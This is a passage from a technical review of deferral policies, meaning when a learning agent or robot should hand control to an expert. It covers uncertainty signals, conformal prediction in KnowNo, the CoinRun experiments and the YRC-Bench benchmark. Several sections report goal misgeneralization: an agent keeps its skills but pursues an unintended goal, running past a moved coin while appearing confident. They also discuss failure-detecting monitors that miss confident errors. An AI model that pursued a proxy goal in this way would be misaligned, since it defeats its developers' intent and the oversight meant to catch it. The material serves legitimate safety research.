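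μ(s) = (1/|A|) Σₐ var(Q₁(s, a), …, Q_h(s, a))

The agent asked for advice when μ exceeded a preset threshold, which was 0.11 in a grid world and 0.10 in the video game Pong. With two heads, μ sometimes spiked when the agent met something new, while with 100 it fell smoothly during training. But each extra head adds parameters to train, and the main experiments used five heads.

This signal measures epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the environment. In the grid world, an agent standing next to a hole has a 25% chance of falling in, whichever action it takes. Once all five heads have learned this, their estimates should agree and the variance should be low, even though the agent is in one of the most dangerous places on the map. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for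 Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures both kinds of uncertainty by having each head predict a whole distribution of possible returns. Differences between the heads' distributions indicate a lack of experience, and the spread among the worst outcomes of the intended action indicates how much uncertainty comes from chance.

A frozen novice is usually a single network with a single head, so its developers would have to train extra networks or heads for comparison. Even then, networks trained on the same data can share a mistake. The same training would push ten CoinRun agents to run right, so their agreement would not show where the coin was.

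### Predicting how the task will end

Some dangerous situations are familiar to the agent, so a novelty detector won't flag them. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) give the example of a robot moving a fork or spoon close to a person's mouth. The robot may have done this hundreds of times, but there is very little room for error. They call such moments bottlenecks and detect them with a network trained to estimate the chance that the robot will reach its goal.

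The network, Q, learns from recorded steps. If the state is a goal state, its target is 1. Otherwise the target is γ times its own estimate for the next state, where γ is slightly below 1. Success thus spreads backwards from the goal, one step at a time, and paths that never reach the goal get values near zero. The signal is

Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a).

Because of the factor γ, this estimate is not a pure probability. With γ = 0.99, a robot that is certain to succeed in 20 steps has a Q of 0.82 and a risk of 0.18, so distance from the goal adds to the estimated risk. This is less of a problem because the estimate only has to separate risky states from the rest. A bigger limitation is that the estimate comes from a trained network, so Hoque and colleagues trust it only near the states the network trained on and use ensemble disagreement to detect unfamiliar states.

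An agent can also ask for help with states or actions that it predicts may be irreversible, as in a method by Xie and colleagues that Trinh and colleagues cite. More recent monitors predict the consequences of the action the robot is about to take. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) train one network to recognise failure in the current camera image and another to predict what the proposed action will lead to, so that a warning can come before the robot moves.

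An accurate prediction of failure doesn't show that help would change the outcome, as with the delivery robot already in the wrong corridor. *RESCUE* (2026) therefore judges robot monitors by restoring the robot to the state in which an alarm went off and measuring whether intervening from there helps. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) found that, in language-model agents, the signal that best detected failing runs also fired during successful ones and was not the best guide to when to intervene. The paper's method learns to estimate the effect of intervening at each step, and separately limits how often it disturbs runs that were going well. This is closer to the comparison of long-run values that a deferral policy needs, but it requires data on the effects of interventions, which developers don't have if the expert is absent during training.

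### Thresholds from percentiles

A signal's raw value means little by itself, since an anomaly score of 4.25 may be extreme for one detector and ordinary for another. A common way to set a threshold is to run the novice on its training tasks, record the signal at every step, and use a percentile of those values. Suppose the maximum probabilities on ten training steps, sorted from low to high, are 0.41, 0.55, 0.62, 0.70, 0.78, 0.85, 0.90, 0.94, 0.97 and 0.99. A threshold of 0.60 would have triggered a request on the two lowest of these steps, or 20%. For entropy or an anomaly score, where high values indicate trouble, the 80th percentile gives the same rate.

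This method needs no expert and no examples of failure, but it sets only how often the agent would ask for help on familiar tasks. It doesn't predict how often the agent will be wrong when it doesn't ask, or how often it will ask once conditions change. In CoinRun, Trinh and colleagues found that a threshold at a given percentile led to requests on very nearly that percentage of steps. This suggests that moving the coin didn't make the novice noticeably less confident overall, since lower confidence should have raised the rate of requests.

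### Conformal prediction and KnowNo

Conformal prediction sets the threshold to control errors. It uses labelled examples and a model's confidence scores, even unreliable ones, to work out how many options the model must keep for its list to include the right one with a chosen probability. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used this idea to build KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with a large language model.

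Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds a fifth, E, for an option not listed. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the probability it assigns to each letter is used as its confidence, f, in that option. Options with high enough confidence go into a prediction set. If the set holds exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot asks a person for help.

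The cut-off comes from N calibration scenarios in which someone has marked the right answer. Each gets a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the right answer, so a high score means that the model did badly. If ε is the error rate the user will accept, the system puts the scores in ascending order and takes the one in position

⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q̂. The prediction set contains every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q̂.

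With nine calibration scenarios and an accepted error rate of 20%, q̂ is the eighth-smallest score, because 10 × 0.8 = 8. If the scores are 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41, 0.60 and 0.85, q̂ is 0.60 and an option needs a confidence of at least 0.40 to stay in the set. If the model gives 0.48 to the plastic bowl and 0.44 to the metal one, both stay in the set and the robot asks for help. If it gives 0.75 to the plastic bowl and 0.15 to the metal one, the robot goes ahead with the plastic bowl. The robot also asks for help if the set is empty because no option reaches 0.40.

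The guarantee comes from how the scores rank. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the nine calibration scenarios, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. It has an 80% chance of being no higher than the eighth-lowest calibration score, in which case the right option is in the set. The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate, but a worse model produces larger sets and more questions. On kitchen tasks with a target of 85%, KnowNo planned correctly 87% of the time with either language model, but it asked for help in 67% of cases with PaLM-2L and 86% with GPT-3.5.

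#### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is an average over scenarios. A robot with 90% coverage could be right on every common request and always wrong on a rare type that makes up a tenth of requests. The basic version also averages over possible calibration sets, but a user has only one, which might be unrepresentative. Ren and colleagues therefore tighten the cut-off so that, with 99% probability, the robot reaches the target coverage with the calibration set they drew. They used 400 examples, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step tasks.

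Multi-step tasks need another adjustment because each action affects later situations. KnowNo treats a whole sequence as one example and scores it by the step at which the model had the least confidence in the right answer. In a test where a robot arm sorted toy food, the robot completed 74% of tasks against a target of 75%, compared with 38% without help. It asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. A robot that asked every time would also meet the target, so the guarantee's usefulness depends on how many questions the method avoids.

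The guarantee also covers the plan, not its execution. In the kitchen tests, the robot planned correctly 87% of the time but completed only 76% of tasks. The guarantee assumes that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly, that the robot can carry out each step, and that the person answers truthfully and correctly.

Distribution shift breaks the argument about ranks, because the new score is no longer equally likely to take any place in the order. Suppose the robot from the worked example moves to a kitchen with unfamiliar appliances, where the model's confidence in the right option falls below 0.40 in half the cases. Coverage is then 50% instead of the advertised 80%. In some of those cases, a single wrong option will pass the cut-off, and the robot will carry it out without asking. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026)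 shows that changing the settings a language model runs with can be enough to invalidate the calibration, even when the tasks stay the same.

### A successor that checks what the robot can do

Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions and to cover more of what can go wrong. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model to make its prediction sets smaller. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out any plan it chooses.

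In one system, a robot arm samples ten candidate motions from its trained policy. A learned simulator predicts where each would lead, and a vision-language model describes the results in words. A second model then picks the description that best fits the user's instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. Conformal prediction uses this model's confidence to build a set of plausible options. If the set contains a single motion, the robot carries it out. If it contains several options, the robot asks the user what they meant. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take over and guide the arm.

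The model that picked the motion was badly overconfident at first. In one example, the instruction was to put a block in the hole on the user's dominant-hand side, and all ten motions went to the right. The model chose the right-hand hole without accounting for the chance that the user was left-handed. Yuan and colleagues reduced this overconfidence by having the model first list what the user might mean, with a probability for each meaning, and then judge the motions under each one. Prompting it to reason step by step worked less well. It then treated nearly every instruction as ambiguous, and in some tests it asked for clarification almost every time.

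The system was calibrated on 80 cases, half with ambiguous instructions, and tested on 40 more with a target of 85%. The table compares the average share of each run during which a person had to intervene under this system and two older arrangements.

| Task | Yuan and colleagues | A person watches and steps in | The robot asks when an ensemble disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a cup in a bin | 6% | 10% | 16% |
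| Inserting a block | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Placing a nut on a peg (simulated) | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

Ensemble disagreement led to the most interventions, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to noisy variation among motions that would all have worked. The comparison is slightly biased toward their system because they count a spoken question as only one step of intervention. There is also less evidence on success rates. For ambiguous instructions in the cup task, calibration and clarification raised the success rate by 15 percentage points over the same system without them, or three more successes in 20 trials. Learning from the interventions changes the robot's policy, so they have to recalibrate the system.

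### Confident errors

All these signals depend on what a network learned from past data, and a network can be confidently wrong. Suppose a robot chooses between "fast" and "slow", and its logit for "fast" exceeds its logit for "slow" by twice the distance in metres to the nearest obstacle. The distance never exceeded 2 metres in training, and at 2 metres the robot gives "fast" a probability of 98.2%. The robot then approaches a glass wall that its sensor cannot detect. The sensor reads 5 metres, which is outside the training range, and the probability of "fast" rises to 99.995%. Maximum probability, margin and entropy all indicate that the robot needs less help than it did in training.

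A novelty detector might catch this case because 5 metres is outside the training range, but it would miss a reading of 1.5 metres. The members of an ensemble trained on the same readings could easily agree on "fast", and a risk estimate learned in rooms without glass would probably not be high.

An agent's uncertainty may be low because the agent is competent or because its network has no representation of the problem. The signal can therefore justify a request for help but can't show that the agent is safe without it. To find out which explanation is right, developers need other evidence, such as trials in which they count failures on steps where the agent did not ask for help.

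## A frozen agent with an expert on call: the CoinRun experiments

The CoinRun study by Trinh and colleagues, released in October 2024 and presented at a NeurIPS workshop on trustworthy agents, is still the clearest small trial of an expert overriding a frozen novice. It compares several signals on the same agent and examines when in a level each one triggered a request for help.

### What the novice learned in training

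The test comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which separates two ways an agent can fail when conditions change. In a capability failure, the agent stops acting sensibly, for example by getting stuck. In goal misgeneralization, it keeps its skills but uses them for the wrong end. When the coin was moved, the CoinRun agent still avoided enemies and obstacles competently while heading for the end of the level. The reward was correct, since it was always for the coin, but going right was apparently easier to learn.

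Langosco and colleagues also tried making the end wall permeable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, so "go right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall".

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) narrow the definition by requiring that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further training would enable it to do the task well. Otherwise, the failure is just a lack of skill. They repeated the CoinRun test with a different training algorithm, and their agent also ran to the end of the level.

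An agent that ignores the coin can still get it. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude program that only moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. At 10 points per coin, the trained agent would average about 5.9 points, so an expert's help could add only about four more. Shah and colleagues found that their agent scored nearly the same when they made the coin invisible, which suggests that it was hitting coins by accident.

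The problem is easy to fix if developers know what will change. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced it. In Shah and colleagues' version, training with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to handle coins anywhere.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that ordinary training can leave an agent with the wrong goal when levels that distinguish it from the intended goal are rare enough. Suppose 1% of training levels have a moved coin, scores run from 0 to 1, and training stops once the agent is within 0.02 of the best possible average. An agent that ignores the coin loses at most 0.01 on average, so training can stop while the agent still ignores it. The paper's remedy is an adversary that keeps choosing levels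 where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. For an agent that ignores the coin, those are levels where the coin has moved. In the paper's experiments, this approach was more robust than ordinary training, though not always successful. It requires a simulator that can produce such levels and a reward that is correct in them. The paper suggests asking for help when no such levels are available before deployment.

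### The design

Trinh and colleagues trained both the novice and the expert with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The expert trained on levels with moved coins, and the novice was then run on 1,000 levels of that kind. Whenever the deferral policy asked for help, the expert's action replaced the novice's for that step only.

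They tried many percentile thresholds for each signal. They did not penalize queries, since the right penalty depends so much on the application. Instead, they plotted average reward against the ask-for-help percentage, the share of steps in a run on which the agent asked for help. A method is better than another if it earns more reward at every percentage. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much help the expert can give.

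Under this measure, five requests in a 50-step run and 100 requests in a 1,000-step run both count as 10%. Runs in which the agent misses the coin can be very long because they may last until time runs out.

### Requests at the far wall

Five of the methods used the novice's output to decide when to ask the expert for help. Their signals were the maximum probability, the entropy, the probability of the sampled action, and the logits (raw scores) of the most likely action and the sampled one. All five beat the novice acting alone, even when they asked for help very rarely. The differences between the five were not significant.

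Trinh and colleagues found that the agent made most of its requests for help at the far right wall, where the coin had been in training. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level, although the coin's position was the only thing that had changed. They suggest that the agent realizes at the wall that there is no coin. A simpler explanation may be that the novice had almost no practice standing against the wall with the game still running, because reaching the coin ended the level in training. Its output there could be uncertain even if the network did not detect that the coin was missing.

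These late requests could still help because a missed coin in CoinRun stays where it is. Armstrong and colleagues show a level in which the standard agent keeps jumping against the right wall with the coin behind it, while an agent trained on a corrected goal goes back and collects the coin. An expert called at the wall could sometimes do the same. But the expert controls only one step at a time, and the novice may become confident again and turn right as soon as it is clear of the wall.

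### Novelty detection and the random baseline

Trinh and colleagues next tried Deep SVDD, the novelty detector that scores an observation by its distance from the training data. They expected a coin in the middle of a level to score high, since the novice had never seen one there. The detector barely improved on the output signals when it used the raw image, but did clearly better when it used the features in the novice's penultimate layer.

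The random baseline, which asks for help with the same probability at every step, did about as well as novelty detection and significantly outperformed all five output signals. The feature version of Deep SVDD came closest to the baseline. Like the baseline, it asked for help throughout the level, and Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between its requests and the appearance of the coin. Its advantage over the output signals therefore probably came from spreading its requests out, which doesn't require a detector.

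An invented run shows why spreading requests helps. It lasts 1,000 steps, the limit Armstrong and colleagues give for the game. The agent passes the coin during steps 41 to 60 and reaches the wall at step 100. Two deferral policies each ask on 10% of steps, one only at the wall and the other at random. If the help never changed the course of the run, the requests would fall like this:

| Part of the run | Steps | Requests, wall only | Requests, random (average) |
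|---|---|---|---|
| Before the coin | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| Passing the coin | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Between the coin and the wall | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| At the wall | 900 | 100 | 90 |

The random policy also wastes most of its requests, but it has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of asking at least once while the agent is passing the coin. One expert action can be enough at that point because, as Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) note in *Understanding RL Vision*, their study of a CoinRun agent, pressing "down" immediately after "up" cancels a jump. Requests before the coin can also help by putting the agent on a better path towards it. Trinh and colleagues give much the same explanation, that random requests bring in the expert before the agent has made its mistake.

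This advantage depends on asking fairly often. If the random policy asked on only 1% of steps, it would have an 18% chance of asking during those 20 steps. The advantage also depends on queries carrying little or no penalty. In the earlier example with a query penalty, random asking did slightly worse than never asking. The CoinRun curves show that random requests were better timed than requests based on the novice's output, but not that their benefit would outweigh a penalty for asking. Danesh and colleagues also found random asking surprisingly strong in their larger benchmark.

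### Policies trained on the test levels

Random asking did so well that it might have left little room for improvement. To find out, Trinh and colleagues trained two "skylines", deferral policies that learned by PPO on the test environment itself, with the expert available. At each step, a skyline chose between the novice's action and the expert's. Developers could not normally build one because they would need advance access to the deployment conditions. The skylines show what a good deferral policy could achieve with this novice and this expert.

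Both skylines did far better than every other method, and better than the expert acting alone. Trinh and colleagues don't explain how a combination could beat the expert on the kind of levels the expert had trained on, but this can happen when the novice is better at part of the task. Suppose the novice survives the obstacles in 99% of levels but collects the coin in only 60% of those it survives, while the expert's figures are 95% and 98%. The expert alone succeeds 93% of the time, while a policy that uses the novice for the obstacles and the expert for the coin succeeds 97%.

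The two skylines received different inputs. One received the raw image and learned to call the expert only when the coin was present, on 11.4% of those steps and 0% of the others. "Present" presumably means on screen, since every level has a coin.

The other skyline received only the features from the novice's network. It asked for help on 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. Trinh and colleagues saw that it tended to ask near ledges, where the agent has to decide whether to jump and how far. Many of the levels it trained on had the coin on a ledge, so asking there was a good strategy for a policy that couldn't tell where the coin was.

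### Does the novice represent the coin?

Trinh and colleagues infer from this difference that the novice's features do not capture the coin at all, which would explain why neither the output signals nor the feature version of Deep SVDD responded to it.

Some of the earlier work supports them. Langosco and colleagues' agent is similar to this novice and was trained with the same algorithm, PPO, for the same modified game. Alongside the policy, PPO trains a value estimate, which predicts how much reward is still to come. Using 950 images from different stages of the levels, they found that this estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but a visible coin made no discernible difference to it.

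Training with the coin in a fixed place doesn't always keep a network from detecting it. Hilton and colleagues' agent was also trained by PPO with the coin at the end of the level, and they found a feature that responded to coins in the third of its five convolutional layers. At one point the agent's value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. However, Hilton and colleagues used a different network from Trinh and colleagues, and the original version of the game. They also found the other layers much harder to interpret. Trinh and colleagues took their features from near the end of the network, where information about the coin could have been lost even if an earlier layer had detected it.

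Langosco and colleagues' results are also slightly mixed. Their agent missed the coin slightly less often than they calculated a policy that couldn't see the coin would. Their maps of which pixels affected the value estimate showed a larger effect from the end wall than from the coin, but the coin may still have had some effect.

The skyline's own figures also don't quite fit the explanation. If it asked for help near ledges, and coins were often on ledges, we would expect it to make more requests with the coin present, but it made fewer than half as many. The features must have reflected something that varied with the coin's presence, even if it was only the layout of the level. A policy can also fail to use information in its input, and PPO may have settled on the ledge strategy because it was easy to learn and worked well. Training a small classifier to predict from each layer whether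 the coin is on screen would be a more direct test, but Trinh and colleagues do not report one.

A safer, weaker conclusion is that if the features contained the coin's position, it wasn't in a form that the skyline readily learned to use. Danesh and colleagues' results point in the same direction, since deferral policies that included raw observations did better than those that used only the novice's internals in 15 of their 19 environments. The difference between the two conclusions matters in practice because developers could attach a detector to an earlier layer of a frozen novice if that layer still represents the coin. If no layer does, they need a separate network that takes the image as input.

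Access to the image is not enough, though. The raw-image novelty detector barely beat the output signals, even though its input included the coin. The raw-image skyline used the same kind of input very well because it had learned from rewards on the test levels that the coin mattered. The detector was trained only on examples of normal play, which don't show that a moved coin is more important than an unusual background.

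The training levels seem a more likely cause of the agent's failure to collect moved coins than PPO, because they never required an agent to find the coin. Trinh and colleagues partly attribute the failure to PPO, which they say fails to capture parts of the world that are not immediately relevant to reward. But their expert also learned by PPO and collected moved coins well, and Shah and colleagues' agent learned by another algorithm and still ran past them.

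### One game and a simulated expert

The study covers one game and one change to it, and the novice and the expert learned with the same algorithm. Trinh and colleagues describe training one novice, so the 1,000 levels show how reliably that network behaved, but not how much the results would vary if they trained it again. The output signals would work much better with a change that made the novice's outputs visibly uncertain before it went wrong.

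The expert was a neural network that could answer at any step, with no delay and no penalty for switching. Trinh and colleagues note that longer spells of help would be more realistic, and that a novice able to learn from the expert's actions might need less help over time. These simplifications help the random baseline most. At 10%, it calls the expert about once every ten steps, often in the middle of a jump, for one action each time. A person who had to work out the situation anew at each call probably could not manage this as easily as a network can.

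## Choosing a deferral policy before the expert is available: YRC-Bench

In the CoinRun study, the two deferral policies that did best were trained on the test levels with access to the expert. Developers rarely have the test tasks or the expert before deployment. Danesh and colleagues built a benchmark that assumes developers have only a trained novice and the tasks it trained on. They call the general problem Learning to Yield and Request Control (YRC), because the novice must decide both when to yield control to the expert and when to request it back.

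The novice trains without the expert, so when deployed it faces both unfamiliar tasks and an unfamiliar partner. Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) call this setting YRC-0 in *YRC-Bench*, the journal version of the same paper. The expert adds to the distribution shift, because taking over for a few steps may leave the novice in a state it would never have reached alone.

The novice needs no help on its training tasks, so the best policy on those tasks is never to ask. The usual way to choose a policy, testing candidates under training conditions and keeping the best, therefore fails here. DuoAI's *Problem setting*, part of the guide to a later software package, calls YRC-0 the hardest form of the problem for this reason. The agent trains alone in one environment and has to predict how well it will work with a partner in another.

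The benchmark has 19 environments from three existing collections:

| Collection | Environments | Training tasks | Test tasks | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, small grid worlds | 3 | Smaller or simpler grids, such as a 5×5 room with a locked door | Harder grids, such as an 8×8 room | A network trained on the test tasks |
| Procgen, video games | 11 | Easy levels | Hard levels | A network trained on the test tasks |
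| CLIPort, a simulated robot arm that follows written instructions | 5 | Familiar objects and colours | New shapes and colour combinations | Hand-written rules |

On the test tasks, the novices earned less than half as much reward as the experts in all three collections. CoinRun is one of the Procgen games, but here the levels change from easy to hard, and the novices may fail quite differently from an agent that runs past a moved coin.

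### A price relative to the expert's own reward

To score a deferral policy, Danesh and colleagues subtract a charge from the task reward on each step the expert takes:

rₜ = R(sₜ, aₜ) − α · R̄ if the expert acts,

rₜ = R(sₜ, aₜ) if the novice acts.

R̄ is the expert's average reward per step. They estimate it by running the expert alone on the test tasks and dividing its average return, the total reward in a run, by the average length of a run. The user sets α, the price of help, between 0 and 1. (The first version of the paper left the condition "if the expert acts" out of the formula, though the surrounding text implied it.)

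Suppose the expert gets a total reward of 10 over 50 steps. R̄ is then 0.2, so at α = 0.4 each expert step subtracts 0.08 from the return, and ten of them subtract 0.8. Handing over the whole run subtracts 4, or 40% of the expert's reward. At α = 1, handing over the whole run leaves a return of about zero.

A relative penalty has the same meaning in a game that awards 10 points as in one that awards 1,000. It also grows with the number of expert steps, whereas the CoinRun study measured the share of steps on which the agent asked. With the figures above, asking on 10% of steps incurs a penalty of 0.4 in a 50-step run and 8 in a 1,000-step run. An agent that gets stuck and keeps asking for help therefore incurs a large penalty.

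### One score for many prices

Since the right α depends on the application, Danesh and colleagues try six values, evenly spaced from 1/6 to 1. They plot a policy's average return after charges against α and use the area under the curve as its score. Here are three invented policies working with the expert from the last example:

| Policy | Task reward | Expert steps | Return at α = 1/6 | Return at α = 1 | Area |
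|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 4 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.33 |
| Always asks | 10 | 50 | 8.33 | 0.00 | 3.47 |
| Asks at the right moments | 9 | 10 | 8.67 | 7.00 | 6.53 |

The third policy earns slightly less task reward than the expert but scores almost twice as much as either of the others.

Each score comes from 1,600 test tasks. To estimate how much the score depends on which tasks were sampled, Danesh and colleagues draw 256 results at random for each α, compute the area, and repeat this 1,000 times. The spread of these areas gives the error bars. These would not show how much the score would change if the novice were retrained from scratch, which can matter as much as the choice of tasks.

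The area also gives less information about how policies compare at different values of α than it appears to. If a policy asks in the same way whatever α is, its total penalty for asking grows in proportion to α, so its curve is a straight line. The area under a straight line depends only on its height at the midpoint, so ranking such policies by area is the same as ranking them by return at α = 7/12, or about 0.58. Danesh and colleagues use the whole area to choose one threshold per signal. A hospital where the penalty for asking is small would probably want a threshold that leads to more requests than the one with the largest area.

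### Proposing policies and rehearsing them

Danesh and colleagues split the search for a deferral policy between a proposer, which generates candidate policies, and a validator, which predicts how well each would perform in use and picks the best.

Six of the proposers put a threshold on a single signal. Five signals come from the novice's output (maximum probability, margin, entropy, energy and the largest logit), and the sixth is the anomaly score from Deep SVDD. Because the signals have different ranges, the candidate thresholds are percentiles, as in the CoinRun study. For any signal in any environment, the proposer runs a novice on 64 training tasks and takes eleven candidates from the signal's values. These are the minimum, the maximum, and the 10th to 90th percentiles in steps of ten.

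An ideal validator would try each candidate on the test tasks with the real novice and the real expert. Since YRC-0 rules this out, Danesh and colleagues hold a kind of rehearsal with stand-ins, which they call a simulated validator:

| Role | In use | In the rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Test tasks | Training tasks |
| Expert | The real expert | The trained novice |
| Novice | The trained novice | An under-trained copy |

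The trained novice can stand in for the expert because it performs well on the training tasks. A copy trained by the same method, but with less training, takes the novice's role. The copy gets half as much training in MiniGrid and Procgen, and is trained on 10 demonstrations instead of 100 in CLIPort. The validator runs each candidate policy on the training tasks, where the policy can switch between the two networks with the usual penalties for help, and keeps the candidate with the largest area.

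#### How bad the copy should be

The rehearsal is realistic only if the copy does about as badly on the training tasks as the real novice will on the test tasks. A copy that is far too weak makes asking look more useful than it is, so the validator will tend to choose a policy that asks too often. If the copy is too good, the chosen policy may ask too rarely.

Setting this level requires one fact about the test conditions: the novice's average return on the test tasks. Danesh and colleagues call this a minimal assumption, since nobody could predict test performance without knowing something about how the conditions differ. The average is easy to measure in a video game, but measuring it for a surgical robot would mean letting the robot fail on the new procedure, so developers would have to rely on an estimate.

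Ideally the copy's return on the training tasks would equal the novice's return on the test tasks, but matching them in every environment would have taken too much computing. In the first version of the paper, Danesh and colleagues instead required the copy's return on the training tasks to be at most five times the novice's return on the test tasks and at most half the novice's return on the training tasks. They excluded several environments for failing to meet these limits.

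Suppose a novice averages 9 in training and 3 on the test tasks. The limits for its copy are 15 (five times 3) and 4.5 (half of 9), so any copy that averages 4.5 or less meets both, including one that never scores. The factor of five matters only when the novice's test return is less than a tenth of its training return. These requirements are loose, and because of the exclusions, the results provide little evidence about environments where developers cannot make a suitable copy.

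A copy with the right score can still fail for different reasons than the novice. An under-trained network makes mistakes because it hasn't learned the task, and it is often unsure when it makes them. A fully trained novice may be completely confident in its mistakes when the task has changed, as the agent in the original CoinRun study was. A threshold that catches the copy's errors could therefore miss the novice's.

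The same threshold is also used unchanged for both the copy and the novice, which are different networks. If the novice's longer training gives it larger logits, a cut-off on the largest logit that makes the copy ask for help on 30% of steps might make the novice ask on hardly any.

### What the comparison found

Danesh and colleagues count 23 methods in the first version of the paper and ten in the revised version (the six signals and four simple rules). Some of the difference probably comes from how they counted variants, since Deep SVDD alone appears with seven combinations of inputs. They trained and tested more than 2,600 policies across the 19 environments.

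No method had the highest average score in more than three environments. Danesh and colleagues conclude that developers should try several methods, because success in one environment may not transfer to another. But picking each environment's winner at random would also spread the wins thinly over ten or more methods. In a more direct comparison, the output-based signals beat Deep SVDD in one environment, lost in two and tied in the other 16, which suggests that many of the differences between methods are small. Danesh and colleagues also suggest starting with output-based signals, which need no extra network, unless the new tasks are known to look different in ways that matter.

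The simulated validator seems to have helped. Methods that used it did better as a group than methods that didn't in 14 of the 19 environments, and three of the four most successful methods used it. But this is a fairly easy test, because the methods without a validator were three fixed rules: always ask, never ask, and toss a fair coin at every step. Each method with a validator could be fitted to the environment.

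#### Random asking when help has a price

The fourth simple rule is to ask at random, with a probability chosen in the rehearsal. It beat Deep SVDD and other more complex methods in several environments. Random asking also did well in the CoinRun study, where the agent faced no penalty for getting help. YRC-Bench penalizes every expert step, so the lack of a penalty can't fully explain why random asking does well.

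The range of prices may be part of it. Take again an expert that earns 10 and a novice that earns 4, and suppose that each expert step closes an equal share of the gap between them. If the expert acts on a fraction p of steps, the return at the midpoint price is

4 + 6p − 5.83p = 4 + 0.17p.

The score then barely depends on p, so random asking does about as well as never asking. A signal-based policy has to choose well when to ask to gain anything, and it does worse than either if it chooses badly. Random asking clearly beats never asking only when a little expert control helps a lot, for example when one action is enough to stop the agent jumping over a coin.

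### Finding the weak component

To see how much better a deferral policy could do, Danesh and colleagues trained one as a reference point, using PPO, the algorithm from the CoinRun study, on the test tasks with the real expert. They call it an oracle because it has information that no solution to YRC-0 could have. However, it is only the best policy that PPO found, and a better one may exist. Many benchmarks use human decisions as the reference point. DuoAI's *Skyline* explains that this would be misleading here because an AI agent may not perceive a scene as a person does, so a situation that looks hard to a person may be easy for the agent, and the reverse.

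Existing methods came close to the oracle in three environments: two MiniGrid tasks, one with a locked door and one with a gap in a field of lava, and the Procgen game Climber. Danesh and colleagues suggest that in the lava task the novice was confident on open ground and uncertain at the lava's edge, where a mistake would end the run. A simple threshold can work well when uncertainty and danger coincide like this.

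The gap was much larger with the robot arm. On a task of packing pairs of objects into boxes, the weakest version of the oracle scored 0.83 and the best ordinary method scored 0.73, a relative difference of 13.7%. On the other four CLIPort tasks, the oracle led by at least 20.9%, and by as much as 40.3% for stacking blocks into a pyramid.

Such a gap could arise because the proposer never generated a good policy, or because the validator did not select a good policy that the proposer had generated. Danesh and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by replacing one component at a time with a version that had access to the test conditions.

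They first kept the same candidates but replaced the validator with one that had access to each candidate's actual performance with the expert on the test tasks. In most environments this barely raised the score, so the policy chosen in the rehearsal was usually about as good as any other candidate. The main exceptions were CoinRun and Bossfight, another Procgen game.

Danesh and colleagues next replaced the proposer with the oracle's proposer, which trains neural networks on the test tasks. This improved performance substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. They conclude that the main obstacle is the narrow class of policies that current methods consider.

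#### Why one threshold is too simple

A rule with one threshold treats all states with the same signal alike. Suppose a robot arm sees two identical screws and gives each a probability of 0.5, and either choice is fine. Later it faces a half-closed box and is 80% sure of a motion that will jam the lid. A policy that asks for help when its maximum probability falls below a threshold can't ask about the lid without also asking about the screws, because its confidence is lower with the screws. The query about the screws is wasted, and a threshold high enough to include the lid also triggers a query in every other state where confidence is below 80%.

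A policy can sometimes do better without more information. The oracle version that scored 0.83 on the packing task received only the novice's action probabilities, which are also enough to calculate three of the five output-based signals (maximum probability, margin and entropy). But it could respond to which actions the novice was uncertain between, while a threshold on entropy or maximum probability responds only to how uncertain the novice was.

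Lin and colleagues argue that for language-model agents, a threshold on the agent's confidence can be the wrong rule even for a single decision, because it ignores whether the expert would do any better. They add that using such a rule over a sequence of decisions needs further justification.

#### How far the diagnosis goes

The two replacements together support the conclusion better than either does alone. The improved proposer considered more flexible policies and also learned from the test tasks, and that learning could explain all of its success. But a threshold policy has only one number to set, and the improved validator also used the test tasks to set it. If a large gap still remained, the threshold policies themselves were probably the limit. However, both validators chose from the same eleven thresholds. If the under-trained copy had produced eleven badly placed thresholds, the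 fault would have looked like a limitation of threshold policies.

It is less clear that developers could find the better policies without access to the test conditions. A neural network with thousands of adjustable weights could learn quirks of the rehearsal, such as the particular places where the under-trained copy makes mistakes, and then perform very well in rehearsal but poorly with the real expert. Danesh and colleagues think their validator works well with thresholds partly because a single number leaves little room for such overfitting, and they warn that it may not be reliable enough for richer policies. Improving the proposer may therefore also require a more faithful rehearsal, even though the validator was not the main problem in these tests.

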